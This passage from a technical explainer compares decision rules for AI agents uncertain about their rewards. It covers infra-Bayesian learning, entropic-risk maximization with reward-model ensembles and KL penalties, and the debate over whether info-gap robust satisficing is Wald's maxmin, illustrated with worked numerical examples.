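So far, someone has given the agent its uncertainty set. Infra-Bayesianism, a theory that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, lets the agent learn which set applies. An ordinary Bayesian agent chooses among complete descriptions of its environment, and has few guarantees if none of them is true. An infra-Bayesian agent can use partial hypotheses, such as one specifying only that an action succeeds at least 70% of the time. It assumes the worst about whatever a hypothesis leaves open.

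Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, measure such an agent by how far its total reward over T rounds falls short of T times the maxmin value of a true hypothesis. (They also call this shortfall regret, but they measure it against a guaranteed reward, not the best choice in hindsight.) Their main result identifies which classes of hypotheses an agent can learn. Roughly, it can learn a class if hypotheses that are hard to tell apart recommend actions of similar value. For two important classes, the shortfall grows roughly as √T, so the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. An agent that meets this standard is less timid than one that uses plain maxmin, because as it learns, it earns about as much as the most favourable true hypothesis guarantees. However, the bounds are not tight, and the algorithm isn't computationally efficient.

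In *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, Kosoy and Pathak (2026) found an efficient algorithm for one linear case. The shortfall of their earlier version grew as T^(2/3), and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra improved this to √T, up to logarithmic factors. The case is narrow because it requires the possible outcomes to form a ball. If they form a simplex, the many-dimensional version of a triangle, the problem becomes NP-hard, and even an agent that already knows the true hypothesis can't efficiently find its best action.

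In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built the first working agent of this kind and tested it on a slot machine with two arms. One arm pays out 70% of the time and the other 30%, but in risky worlds the better arm occasionally loses the agent 1,000 points. The infra-Bayesian agent does not assign a probability to being in a risky world.

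| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Its prior for a risky world | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian | 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian | 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian | 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did no better than a Bayesian agent with the right prior, but far better than one with a badly wrong prior. In mostly safe worlds its median regret was about a hundred times higher, which quantifies the old criticism that maxmin agents are too timid. The agent handles only one-step problems with small sets of hypotheses, and its regret still grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

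These agents observe the outcome of each action and, unlike an agent with a learned reward, know exactly what reward it brings, so they are uncertain about the world but not about what counts as success. To use the same methods on a learned reward, a designer would have to find something the agent can observe, such as a user's later verdict, and write hypotheses that connect it to the true reward.

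## How does entropic-risk maximization choose?

An entropic-risk maximizer starts with a probability distribution for each option's true reward. It also considers every other distribution, but gives less weight to those further from the first. A maxmin agent, by contrast, ignores every reward function outside its uncertainty set and lets a barely credible one inside the set influence its choice as much as a likely one.

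The entropic risk of an option is

−β log E[exp(−R/β)],

where E is the average over the believed distribution of the reward R. The agent picks the option for which this number is highest. The risk parameter β is a positive number in the same units as the reward, and a smaller β makes the agent more pessimistic.

Suppose an answer is equally likely to be worth 0 or 10 points, so its average is 5. With β = 5, exp(−R/β) is 1 in the bad case and 0.135 in the good case. These average 0.568, which gives an entropic risk of 2.83. An answer certain to be worth 5 points would still score 5.

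### A contest with an adversary

The formula is the solution to a contest. After the agent picks an option, an imaginary adversary replaces the believed distribution P with a worse one, Q. The adversary can choose any Q but pays the agent β points for each unit of KL divergence between Q and P. The option's score is the least that the agent can end up with:

min over Q of [ average reward under Q + β × KL(Q, P) ].

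The solution takes three steps, with p(r) and q(r) for the probabilities that P and Q give to a reward r.

1. At the adversary's best choice, moving a little probability from one reward to another gains nothing. This requires r + β log(q(r)/p(r)) to be the same for every r.
2. Rearranging gives q(r) = p(r) exp(−r/β) / Z, where Z is the average of exp(−R/β) under P and makes the probabilities add up to one. The adversary has tilted the distribution towards low rewards.
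3. With this q, the payment β × KL(Q, P) equals −(average reward under Q) − β log Z. Adding the average reward cancels the first term and leaves −β log Z, which is the entropic risk.

In the example, the adversary raises the probability of 0 points from 50% to 88%, which lowers the average reward to 1.19. Adding the penalty of 1.64 for changing the probabilities gives a total of 2.83.

### Multiplier preferences

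Economists call this rule multiplier preferences. Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent introduced it in 2001 for decision makers who have a best-guess model of the economy but don't fully trust it. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification*, Hansen and Sargent trace the idea to control engineering in the 1970s and 1980s, where designers worried that shocks to a system might not follow the assumed bell curve.

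A closely related version removes the penalty and instead limits the adversary to distributions within a fixed KL divergence of P, which makes it maxmin over that set. Strzalecki (2011), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences*, notes that applied work uses the version with a penalty because it is easier to handle mathematically.

Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle says that if two options give the same result in some event, that result should not affect the choice between them. Strzalecki also shows that within a broad family of cautious rules that includes maxmin, only multiplier preferences obey this principle. They rank options exactly as an agent would if it maximized the average of −exp(−R/β), a standard way to model dislike of risk. So if an agent faces only unknown probabilities, an observer can't tell from its choices whether it distrusts its beliefs or dislikes risk.

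Ellsberg's urns can separate the two, because one urn has known odds. Someone who values the $100 bet on the 50–50 urn at $50 doesn't dislike ordinary risk. If they value the same bet on the unknown urn at $40, their β is about $122.

### What β does to the three policies

As β grows, the adversary faces a larger penalty for distorting the distribution, and the entropic risk approaches the plain average. As β shrinks towards zero, the penalty almost disappears, and the entropic risk approaches the worst reward that has any probability under P.

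If the reward is normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the formula simplifies to

μ − σ²/(2β).

The adversary slides the whole bell curve down by σ²/β and pays half of that back.

To apply the rule to the three policies, the agent has to treat the error scales as standard deviations of normal distributions. This adds an assumption, since the original table gave no probabilities. The scores are then 4 − 0.5/β for A, 7 − 2/β for B and 12 − 18/β for C.

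| β | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.875 | 6.5 | 7.5 | C |
| 2 | 3.75 | 6 | 3 | B |
| 0.25 | 2 | −1 | −60 | A |

The agent switches from C to B at β = 3.2 and from B to A at β = 0.5.

Maxmin subtracts h times the error scale, so doubling the scale doubles the deduction, whereas entropic-risk maximization quadruples it. At β = 2, the agent treats A as a maxmin agent would with h = 0.25, B as with h = 0.5 and C as with h = 1.5. This suits a learned reward if large error scales are the least trustworthy numbers in the table, but it also makes the choice very sensitive to those scales.

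Anderson, Hansen and Sargent use the statistical theory of detection to choose β in *A Quartet of Semigroups for Model Specification, Robustness, Prices of Risk*. The decision maker should fear a distorted model only if it is hard to distinguish from the original using the available data. At β = 2 the adversary shifts B's distribution by one standard deviation and C's by three. A statistician who saw one true reward and had to say whether it came from the original or the shifted distribution would be wrong 31% of the time for B and 7% for C. But there are no true rewards to observe far from the reference policy, so the method cannot rule out even a tiny β for a policy like C.

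### Combining several reward models

An ordinary reward model gives one score per answer and no distribution. A common remedy is to train several reward models and treat the spread of their scores as the uncertainty. Researchers have combined the scores by averaging them, by taking the lowest, or by subtracting a multiple of their variance from the average. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) shows that all three are special cases of entropic risk. It reduces to the average when β is very large and to the lowest score when β is close to zero. When the scores are normally distributed, it equals the average minus a multiple of the variance. Developers had tuned that multiple by trial and error, but it should be 1/(2β).

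The methods differ most when the reward models' scores fall into distinct groups. Suppose eight of ten models give an answer 10 points and two give it 0.

| β | Entropic risk | Average minus variance/(2β) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.0 | 7.1 |
| 4 | 5.3 | 5.8 |
| 1 | 1.6 | −0.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | −9.8 |

At small β, the variance penalty pushes the score below 0, although no reward model scored the answer that low. Hahami and colleagues point out this flaw but still recommend the variance penalty as the default, because with a handful of reward models, one low score can dominate the exact formula, and the finer features of the distribution are impossible to estimate.

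The variance isn't easy to estimate either. With five models, the estimate's typical relative error is 71%. At β = 4, an error of that size would change C's deduction of 4.5 points by about 3.2, which is more than C's 1-point lead over B.

### The optimistic branch

Hahami and colleagues also derive a formula with the signs reversed,

β log E[exp(R/β)],

which raises the score of an uncertain option. For a normal distribution it is μ + σ²/(2β). At β = 4 it gives A 4.1 points, B 7.5 and C 16.5, and C's lead grows as β shrinks.

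This branch has a respectable derivation. The best policy for RLHF with a KL penalty of strength β multiplies each answer's probability under the reference policy by exp(R/β), then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. Some researchers interpret exp(R/β) as the probability that the answer is "optimal". Under that interpretation, if R is uncertain, applying Bayes' rule means averaging exp(R/β) over the possible values of R, and the highest values dominate that average.

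But the conclusion depends on the interpretation. An agent that maximizes its expected reward minus the KL penalty would use the plain average μ, because its objective depends on no other feature of the distribution. A designer therefore can't decide from probability theory alone whether to reward, ignore or penalize uncertainty. The argument for penalizing it is that optimization selects for overrated answers.

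### Why a KL penalty on the policy is not enough

Developers who already use a KL penalty might think that it makes the agent pessimistic. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, show that this is partly true. Maximizing reward with such a penalty is equivalent to playing against an adversary who alters the rewards. The adversary's worst move lowers the reward of each answer by

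β log(probability under the new policy / probability under the reference policy).

When an answer becomes ten times as likely, the adversary cuts its reward by 2.3β points, whether that reward was estimated from a thousand comparisons or none. The adversary also has to raise the rewards of other answers to compensate for these cuts.

Suppose two answers are equally likely under the reference policy and have the same estimated reward of 8, with standard deviations of 1 and 6. The KL penalty is the same for both, but entropic risk at β = 4 scores them 7.9 and 3.5.

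The penalty measures the divergence between two policies, while entropic risk measures the divergence between two distributions of an answer's reward. Hahami and colleagues use the same β for both for simplicity, but say the two values can differ. Sharing β is sensible in one respect, because a developer who lets the policy move further from the reference policy also makes it more averse to uncertain rewards.

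A penalty on the policy can stand in for pessimism if it grows as fast as the possible error. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) uses the chi-squared divergence for this purpose. If the reward model's typical error on the reference policy's answers is ε, its average error on a new policy's answers can be as large as

ε × √(1 + chi-squared divergence).

With ε = 0.1 and a divergence of 99, that is one point. A chi-squared penalty of suitable strength cancels the part of this error that grows with the divergence. The guarantee covers the average error over a policy's answers, so the penalty still doesn't distinguish a well-supported answer from a doubtful one.

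### Calibrated uncertainty

Entropic risk can correct only for uncertainty the agent knows about. If C's true standard deviation were 6 but the reward models' estimate were 3, its deduction at β = 2 would fall from 9 points to 2.25, and C would score 9.75 and beat B. If all the reward models made the same mistake, their scores would match and there would be no deduction.

*RewardUQ* (2026) compared four ways of estimating a reward model's uncertainty, including groups of models and a Bayesian final layer, and found that none was consistently best. Starting from a model already trained to judge answers often mattered more than the choice of method. Larger models brought diminishing returns, which *RewardUQ* attributes to overconfidence. The uncertainty ranges were fairly well calibrated on benchmark comparisons, but the study did not use them in reinforcement learning.

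Even checking calibration is hard. *POETS* (2026) measures the correlation between the variance across its implicit reward models and their squared error, and proves that a perfectly calibrated group can reach a correlation of at most 57.7% when errors are normally distributed. This is because the variance predicts the typical size of an error, but individual errors still vary randomly.

Reward models can also appear to disagree when they don't. Comparisons determine only the differences between rewards, so two models could rank every answer identically while one scores them all 10 points higher, and that gap would look like severe uncertainty. *RewardUQ* prevents this by training each model to keep its scores centred on zero, a step it says developers often overlook.

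Hahami and colleagues trace some of the miscalibration to the labels. Standard training uses only which answer won, so it treats a 51% preference and a 99% preference the same. They suggest keeping the annotators' degree of confidence and using a training score that rewards accurate probabilities.

### Tails that are too heavy

The average of exp(−R/β) must also be finite. It is always finite if rewards have a lower limit, but without one, very low rewards can be common enough to make it infinite. The entropic risk is then minus infinity, and the agent rejects the option however high its average reward. If this happens to every option, the rule can't rank them.

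*Mitigating optimistic bias in entropic risk estimation and optimization* (Sadana, Delage and Georghiou, 2024) gives the example of an insurer who uses this rule to set the lowest acceptable premium. Losses average 2.4 and follow a gamma distribution, which has a long right tail. The premium is 3.3 at β = 0.5 and 8.0 at β = 0.25. At β = 0.24, no finite premium is high enough.

An agent that works from samples couldn't detect this, because the average of a finite list of numbers is always finite. Estimates from samples can also be wrong when the true value is finite. In simulations with 50 to 500 recorded losses, Sadana and colleagues found that the estimated premium tended to be too low, especially for the most cautious insurers. The exponential average depends heavily on rare, extreme losses, and most samples contain too few of them. An agent using a cautious rule therefore tends to underestimate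 its risk, and more so as β shrinks. Sadana and colleagues correct for this by fitting a distribution with a component for the tail and using it to estimate the bias. For very heavy tails, Hahami and colleagues suggest a different measure, such as the average of the worst 5% of outcomes, which doesn't involve an exponential.

### Sequences of decisions

RLHF usually gives a whole answer a single reward, so the one-step formula is enough. An agent that acts over many steps can apply entropic risk either to its total reward or afresh at each step. In the step-by-step version, the value of a state is

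the highest, over actions, of [ reward now + γ × entropic risk of the next state's value ],

where γ, a number below 1, discounts later rewards. Bahrami, Mortensen and Talebi (2026), in *Provably Efficient Offline Discounted Reinforcement Learning under Recursive Entropic Risk*, build on earlier proofs that the agent can solve this equation by repeated updating, and that some fixed rule, with one action for each state, is optimal. In economics, Hansen, Sargent and colleagues (2004), in *Robust Control and Model Misspecification*, connect such step-by-step contests to ones in which both sides commit to a plan at the start, and to Gilboa and Schmeidler's maxmin.

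The difficulty is the amount of data. Bahrami and colleagues study an agent that has to learn from a fixed set of records, much as a reward model learns from a fixed set of comparisons. The number of records it needs contains a factor that grows roughly as

exp(1 / (β(1 − γ))).

With γ = 0.99, the agent in effect looks 100 steps ahead. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, this factor is about 22,000 at β = 10 and about 485 million at β = 5. Exponential growth is provably unavoidable in the worst case. The agent also needs more records if the data rarely contain the actions the best policy would take.

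This agent knows its rewards and is unsure only about which state comes next, but an error in a learned reward can persist from step to step. Suppose each of ten undiscounted steps has a reward with a standard deviation of 1. If the errors are independent, the total has a variance of 10 and the deduction is 5/β. If the reward model makes the same error every time, the variance is 100 and the deduction should be 50/β, ten times what an agent would deduct if it treated the errors as independent.

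## Is robust satisficing only maxmin under another name?

Robust satisficing and maxmin use the same sets and the same worst-case rewards. Even so, Ben-Haim called info-gap "radically different from all current theories" of decision under uncertainty in his 2006 book on the method. Moshe Sniedovich, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, began a campaign against it at the end of that year. His main complaint in *Frequently Asked Questions about Info-Gap Decision Theory* is that info-gap works outwards from a best guess that may be badly wrong. He also argues that its central formula is Wald's maxmin in another form, and gives a proof.

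### The proof

Sniedovich (2011), in *A classical decision theoretic perspective on worst-case analysis*, turns the search for the most robust option into a game against an adversary called Nature. The agent moves first and picks a pair, made up of an option q and a horizon h. Nature sees the pair and then picks any u from the set U(h). The agent's payoff is

- h, if R(q, u) ≥ R_c
- minus infinity, if R(q, u) < R_c.

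A larger h gives a higher payoff if the threshold holds, but it also gives Nature a larger set from which to choose a value that violates the threshold. The proof has three steps.

1. If any u in U(h) puts the option below the threshold, Nature picks it, and the pair is worth minus infinity.
2. If no u in U(h) does so, the pair is worth h whatever Nature picks.
3. The best pair therefore has the largest h at which some option still meets the threshold in the worst case. That h is the greatest robustness available, and the option is the robust satisficer's choice.

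In symbols,

max over q and h of [ min over u in U(h) of the payoff ] = max over q of robustness(q, R_c),

and the left-hand side is a maxmin problem. With R_c = 3, some of the pairs open to the agent are:

| Pair | Lowest reward Nature can cause | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| A, h = 1 | 3 | 1 |
| C, h = 1.5 | 3 | 1.5 |
| B, h = 2 | 3 | 2 |
| B, h = 2.5 | 2 | minus infinity |
| C, h = 2 | 0 | minus infinity |

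The best pair is B with h = 2, which matches B's robustness of 2.

Ben-Haim objects that unbounded sets have no worst case. Sniedovich replies that a threshold has only two outcomes, met and missed. Policy C can miss the threshold R_c = 3 once h exceeds 1.5. At h = 100 its reward could be as low as −588, but in this game that is no worse than a reward of 2.9, because both miss the threshold.

The proof is no longer in dispute. Sniedovich's *When the Info-Gap Spin Goes Marching in!* reports that Ben-Haim has publicly said at least twice that the proof is mathematically correct. It also quotes two researchers who use info-gap, Bryan Beresford-Smith and Colin Thompson, accepting in 2009 that the theory is formally equivalent to Wald's model.

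### Two meanings of maxmin

The agent in Sniedovich's game maximizes a horizon, whereas an ordinary maxmin agent maximizes its worst reward at a horizon fixed in advance. Both fit Wald's general scheme, which allows any set of decisions, any set of states for each decision, and any payoff.

That scheme is very broad. Sniedovich's theorem covers every problem in which an agent maximizes something subject to a requirement that must hold in the worst case. Plain maximization also fits the scheme if Nature can pick only the nominal estimate. So does entropic-risk maximization, in which Nature picks a distribution and incurs a penalty for distorting it. A plain maximizer chooses C, and a very pessimistic entropic-risk maximizer chooses A, so a designer can't tell what an agent will do just from knowing that its rule fits the scheme.

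The proof does undermine the claim of radical novelty. Sniedovich (2010) adds in *A bird's view of info-gap decision theory* that info-gap robustness is the same quantity as the radius of stability, an established measure of how far a system can move from a given point before it may become unstable.

Ben-Haim's side had compared robust satisficing with ordinary maxmin. Sniedovich (2008), in *Anatomy of a Misguided Maximin/Minimax Formulation of Info-Gap's Robustness Model*, objects that this version leaves out the threshold R_c and fixes h, although Wald's scheme doesn't require a fixed h. He mocks the comparison by likening it to a proof that there are no kangaroos in Australia which assumes that searching downtown Melbourne is enough. His objection is a fair answer to the claim that no maxmin model can reproduce info-gap. But choosing a design when h is known and there is no threshold is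 still a different problem from trying to meet a threshold when h is unknown.

### Describing a choice and making one

Ben-Haim's reply relies on that difference. In *Monetary policy under uncertainty*, Ben-Haim, Akram and Eitrheim (2007) describe an "observational equivalence" and a "behavioral difference" between the two rules. An observer who sees an agent pick B can explain the choice equally well as maxmin with h = 2 or as robust satisficing with R_c = 3. Entropic risk would also explain it.

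| Choice | Threshold R_c | Horizon h | Risk parameter β |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | below 1 | above 3 | below 0.5 |
| B | 1 to 4.5 | 1.25 to 3 | 0.5 to 3.2 |
| C | 4.5 to 12 | below 1.25 | above 3.2 |

To convert an h into an R_c, the observer sets the threshold R_c to the best reward that any policy guarantees at that h. The maxmin choice meets this threshold up to h, while every other policy is already below it at h. The thresholds are therefore 6 points for h = 1, 3 points for h = 2 and 0 points for h = 4.

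Ben-Haim notes that, because of this link, algorithms written for maxmin can often find the most robust option too. Suppose R_c = 6. Trying h = 2 first gives a best guarantee of only 3 points, so h is too large. At h = 1 the best guarantee is exactly 6, from C, so the search ends.

A decision maker doesn't have the observer's freedom. Finding that the guaranteed reward is too low doesn't change a designer's belief that errors can reach h = 2. Ben-Haim argues that the two rules are different because they can disagree wherever robustness curves cross. The curves for B and C cross at a threshold of 4.5 and a horizon of 1.25. Between these two policies, a maxmin agent with any h above 1.25 prefers B, and a robust satisficer with any R_c between 4.5 and 12 prefers C. A single agent can easily have both an h and an R_c in those ranges.

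Sniedovich accepts that ordinary maxmin agrees with info-gap only at a "magic value" of h that nobody knows in advance, and points out that the game finds this value as part of its solution. That is true, but it supports Ben-Haim's practical point, because an ordinary maxmin agent needs the value at the start.

### When the two rules disagree

Suppose the designer believes errors can reach h = 2 and requires 6 points. No policy can guarantee 6 points at that level of error, a situation Ben-Haim considers very common. Maxmin picks B, which guarantees 3 points. Robust satisficing picks C, because C's robustness is 1 and B's is 0.5. It does so even though C's worst reward at h = 2 is 0.

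| Shortfall, in error scales | Reward of B | Reward of C | Meets R_c = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 | both |
| 1 | 5 | 6 | C only |
| 1.25 | 4.5 | 4.5 | neither |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | neither |

C is the sensible choice if falling short of the target by any amount means ruin. If a firm must repay a loan of 6 points tomorrow or close, B's guarantee of 3 doesn't help it. C still yields 6 under errors up to twice as large as B can tolerate, relative to each option's error scale. *Robust satisficing and the probability of survival* (Ben-Haim, 2014) applies the rule to foraging and finance, where falling just short can be as final as falling far short.

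If the size of a miss matters, C looks riskier than B. Assuming the error scales are standard deviations of normal distributions, as for entropic risk, C has an 84% chance of reaching 6 points, against 69% for B. But when C misses, it falls short by 3.2 points on average, compared with 1.3 for B. Averaged over all outcomes, with successes counted as zero, the shortfall is 0.50 points for C and 0.40 for B. C is also about a hundred times as likely to end up below zero (2.3% against 0.02%). A designer who cares only about the chance of a miss should choose C, and one who minds each missing point equally should choose B. The fragility rule also selects B at this threshold.

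Most learned rewards don't drop sharply at the threshold, since an answer slightly below the standard is usually better than a terrible one. C's 84% is also probably too high, because optimization favours policies with inflated estimates. B therefore seems the better choice for an agent with a learned reward.

Robust satisficing can also be the more cautious of the two rules. If the designer still believes that h = 2 but needs only 0 points, robust satisficing picks A, which stays above zero up to h = 4. Maxmin still picks B, which guarantees 3 points at h = 2 against A's 2. If errors can't exceed h = 2, choosing A gives up a guaranteed point for protection against larger errors that cannot happen. A designer who is less sure about h might think the protection worth losing a point.

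Akram, Ben-Haim and Eitrheim (2007), in *Robust-satisficing monetary policy under parameter uncertainty*, compared the two rules in an economic model with uncertain parameters and found that the robust-satisficing policies were generally less aggressive than the maxmin ones. Whether they are less aggressive depends on the threshold, as the three policies show. They also argue that a robust-satisficing policy is never less robust than a maxmin policy. This is true by definition, as is the claim that no policy has a better worst case at the chosen h than the maxmin policy.

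### Why satisfice at all?

A planner can want robustness and still want more than a good-enough result. In *Tough enough?*, Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) see no strict logical link between robustness and satisficing, and ask why a planner should not optimize robustly instead of satisficing. They discuss Robust Decision Making, a method developed at the RAND Corporation that tests policies in many simulated futures.

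Mogensen and Thorstad defend robust satisficing by comparing it with approval voting, in which voters mark every candidate they find acceptable and the candidate with the most marks wins. Possible futures correspond to voters and policies to candidates, and a policy gets a mark for each future in which it does well enough. They argue that robust satisficing may share some of approval voting's well-known attractions.

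The analogy also shows a drawback, since an approval ballot doesn't record how strongly a voter objects. With a threshold of 6, a future where C earns 5.9 points and one where it earns −20 each count as one missing approval. Info-gap uses the same yes-or-no verdicts, but it measures how far the nearest "no" is from the estimate rather than counting them.

### Where entropic risk fits

Entropic risk penalizes the adversary β points for each unit of KL divergence. Replacing this penalty with a fixed limit of r units turns entropic risk into maxmin over a set of distributions. A Lagrange multiplier links the two versions. It is the penalty per unit at which an adversary with no limit would choose to use exactly r units.

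For normally distributed rewards, the link is easy to work out. Sliding a bell curve with standard deviation σ down by d points uses d²/(2σ²) units of KL divergence. A budget of r therefore allows a slide of σ√(2r), which lowers the average reward to

μ − σ√(2r).

This is the worst reward in the three-policy example if h = √(2r). A budget of 2 units, for instance, corresponds to h = 2. An adversary who pays for each unit slides the curve by σ²/β, so the two slides match when

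β = σ/h.

At h = 2, the matching β is 0.5 for A, 1 for B and 3 for C. An entropic-risk maximizer has to use a single β for all three, so it cannot reproduce all the maxmin scores. It can still reproduce the choice if it uses the β that matches the policy maxmin picks. Maxmin picks B, and B also has the highest entropic score at β = 1, with 5 against 3.5 for A and −6 for C.

For normal rewards this always works. Write σ* for the winner's standard deviation and σ for a rival's. The winner's entropic lead over the rival is then at least

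h(σ* − σ)² / (2σ*),

which is never negative. But the designer has to know which policy wins under maxmin before calculating this β, so the formula can describe a maxmin choice but can't replace the calculation.

The match also fails when the problem changes. Suppose the stakes rise tenfold, so that the estimates become 40, 70 and 120 and the error scales 10, 20 and 60. Maxmin with h = 2 still picks B, but entropic risk with β = 1 and robust satisficing with R_c = 3 now pick A. Because β and R_c are amounts of reward, while the horizon h is a pure number, the designer would have to raise β to 10 and R_c to 30 to keep choosing B at the same point on the curves.

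Entropic risk can favor a policy that neither maxmin nor robust satisficing would ever pick. An example is a fourth policy with an estimate of 9 and an error scale of 4. Maxmin never picks it, because C has a better worst case up to h = 1.25, B has a better one from there to h = 3, and A has a better one after that. Robust satisficing never picks it either. At β = 3.2, entropic risk gives it 6.5 points, against 6.4 for both B and C. Entropic risk deducts in proportion to the square of the error scale, so it penalizes C more and policies with intermediate error scales less.

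### What the designer has to know

The h that maxmin needs is hard to supply, Ben-Haim argues, because under severe uncertainty the extremes are what people know least about.

Robust satisficing needs a threshold instead, and in practice people may care about one even when they talk of maximizing. Ben-Haim's *Why Risk Analysis is Difficult, and Some Thoughts on How to Proceed* (2012) gives the example of stockbrokers who advertise that they will maximize their clients' wealth, but who boast at the end of the year of having beaten other brokers. To attract clients, they only need to beat the competition. (They do not know at the start of the year what return that will take, so even a natural threshold can be uncertain.)

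A designer can use robust satisficing to rank the policies without an h, but not to judge whether the best one is safe enough to use. With R_c = 6, C's robustness of 1 is reassuring if errors rarely exceed one error scale, but alarming if they often reach three. Ben-Haim treats "how robust is robust enough?" as a value judgement, but the answer also depends on how large the errors are likely to be. The designer therefore needs at least a rough idea of h to decide whether to deploy the agent at all.

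The choice of β determines how steeply entropic risk increases the weight on bad rewards. Lowering a reward by β points multiplies its weight in the average by 2.7. At β = 2, a reward of 0 weighs 20 times as much as a reward of 6, and a reward of −6 weighs 400 times as much. A robust satisficer with a threshold of 6 treats 0 and −6 as equal failures, while a maxmin agent counts every point lost in the worst case equally. Entropic risk comes closest to the view of a designer who thinks large misses are disproportionately bad but has no particular threshold in mind.

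## Can a method that starts from a best guess cope with severe uncertainty?

Ben-Haim recommends info-gap for situations where even the best models and data are highly uncertain, and says that people who understand a system well can use probability theory instead. Yet an info-gap calculation starts from a best guess, which is least reliable in those situations. Critics have objected to how far from that guess the analysis extends, to how it measures errors, and to the idea that robustness makes success more likely.

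### Stopping at the first failure

An option's robustness depends on how far from the best guess it first misses the threshold, not on what happens farther out. Sniedovich (2022), in *Review 2-2022*, points out that the same is true of the radius of stability, and quotes uses of that term going back to 1957. The measure suits a power grid whose operators know its current state and want to know how much extra demand it can take.

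Under severe uncertainty, the best guess may be far from the true value. Suppose the reward depends on one unknown number u, which can lie anywhere from 0 to 100, and the best guess is 20.

| Option | Good enough when u is | Robustness | Share of the range where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | between 10 and 30 | 10 | 80% |
| E | anywhere except between 25 and 27 | 5 | 2% |

A robust satisficer picks D, although E is good enough almost everywhere. If u could be as high as 1,000, D would fail on 98% of the range and E on 0.2%, but D's robustness would still be 10 and E's would still be 5. Sniedovich calls the unexamined region the "No-man's Land" of info-gap. Its share of the possibilities grows quickly with the number of unknowns. With ten numbers like u, each with u's original range, a guarantee against errors of up to 10 in each covers only about a ten-millionth of the possible combinations.

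Ben-Haim replies that the analysis isn't local, because the sets usually expand without limit. He adds that it measures how wrong the guess can be before the outcome becomes unacceptable, rather than assuming the guess is right. The sets do expand without limit, but D's robustness doesn't depend on any set beyond h = 10. And if u is 100, the guess is wrong by 80 but E is still acceptable. Robustness measures only the largest error that is safe in every direction, which is narrower than how wrong the guess can be.

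Ben-Haim accepts that a different best guess will usually change the decision. Here, lowering the guess slightly, from 20 to 17, reduces D's robustness to 7 and raises E's to 8, so the robust satisficer switches to E.

This example works because E fails in an isolated region close to the guess. The philosopher Jan Sprenger raised a similar worry in a 2011 paper, that robustness can mislead when the region of acceptable outcomes has an awkward shape, as it may in climate science. Sniedovich discusses the paper in *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2011). For policies A, B and C the region is simple, because the worst reward falls steadily as h grows.

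Learned rewards mostly avoid this problem too. A policy's expected true reward is an average over its responses, so if an error in the reward function grows without changing its pattern, the expected reward changes at a constant rate. A policy that misses the threshold at one size of error therefore misses it at every larger size, and pockets like E's don't occur. They can occur if the agent is also unsure how the world works. And the guess may still be so far from the truth that no policy is robust to an error that large.

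### Measuring one error against another

When several quantities are uncertain, a single h must cover errors in all of them. The analyst therefore has to decide how large an error in one quantity counts as equal to a given error in another.

Suppose policy F earns one point for each unit of weight users put on accuracy, and policy G earns six points for each unit they put on brevity. The estimated weights are 10 for accuracy and 2 for brevity, so the estimated rewards are 10 for F and 12 for G. To reach a reward of R_c = 6, F needs an accuracy weight of at least 6, and G needs a brevity weight of at least 1.

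| How the analyst measures errors | Robustness of F | Robustness of G | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| In units of weight | 4 | 1 | F |
| As a percentage of the estimate | 40% | 50% | G |

Sprenger complains that even standard works on info-gap often make this choice without discussing it. One answer, used in Ben-Haim's examples, is to divide each error by its typical size. In Ben-Haim's model of monetary policy, for instance, a central bank has an estimate and an approximate error for each of two coefficients that describe public expectations. Dividing by typical errors works if the bank has a record of past errors. But Ben-Haim adds that the approximate errors "are not thought to be accurate". The ranking can depend on them. If typical errors are 2 for the accuracy weight and 0.25 for the brevity weight, F's robustness is 2 and G's is 4. If they are 1 and 0.5, F's is 4 and G's is 2.

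Measuring error in percentages causes a further problem for learned rewards, which have no natural zero. If an analyst ignores the error scales of A, B and C and assumes that each estimate could be wrong by the same percentage, then with R_c = 3, A can tolerate an error of 25%, B 57% and C 75%, so the analyst picks C. Subtracting 3.5 points from every reward and from the threshold changes the estimates to 0.5, 3.5 and 8.5 and the threshold to −0.5. The policies can then tolerate errors of 200%, 114% and 106%, so the analyst switches from C, the boldest policy, to A, the most timid, even though only the arbitrary baseline has changed.

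### Why should robustness bring success?

An info-gap model doesn't rank the values of u by likelihood. In 1994, before info-gap had its name, Ben-Haim warned that judging the likelihood of failure from this kind of tolerance would be "deceptive and could be dangerous". Some later users were less careful. Sniedovich quotes a 2008 paper in which Burgman and colleagues write that info-gap seeks the decisions "most likely to achieve a minimally acceptable" outcome. He also quotes a 2009 report for the British government that discussed using info-gap to manage flood risk. The report found the approach paradoxical because it seemed to assume that futures become less likely the further they lie from the starting description.

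The choice between D and E depends on whether this assumption is true.

| What is true of u | Chance that D succeeds | Chance that E succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Normal around 20, standard deviation 5 | 95% | 92% |
| Normal around 20, standard deviation 10 | 70% | 93% |
| Equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100 | 20% | 98% |

D is the better choice only if the guess is good, so a user who prefers D because it is more robust is relying on the guess.

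Ben-Haim's proxy theorems give conditions under which a more robust option is also more likely to succeed. Besides the one described earlier, one theorem covers outcomes that depend on a single unknown number. It applies when the outcome gets steadily worse as the number moves in one direction, and neither the probabilities nor the info-gap sets for that number depend on which option the agent picks.

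Each option has a breaking point, the value of the unknown number at which it starts to miss the threshold. The more robust option's breaking point is farther away, so it succeeds whenever the less robust option does, and in some other cases as well. Its chance of success is therefore at least as high, whatever the distribution. D and E don't meet the conditions, because E fails between 25 and 27 and then succeeds again.

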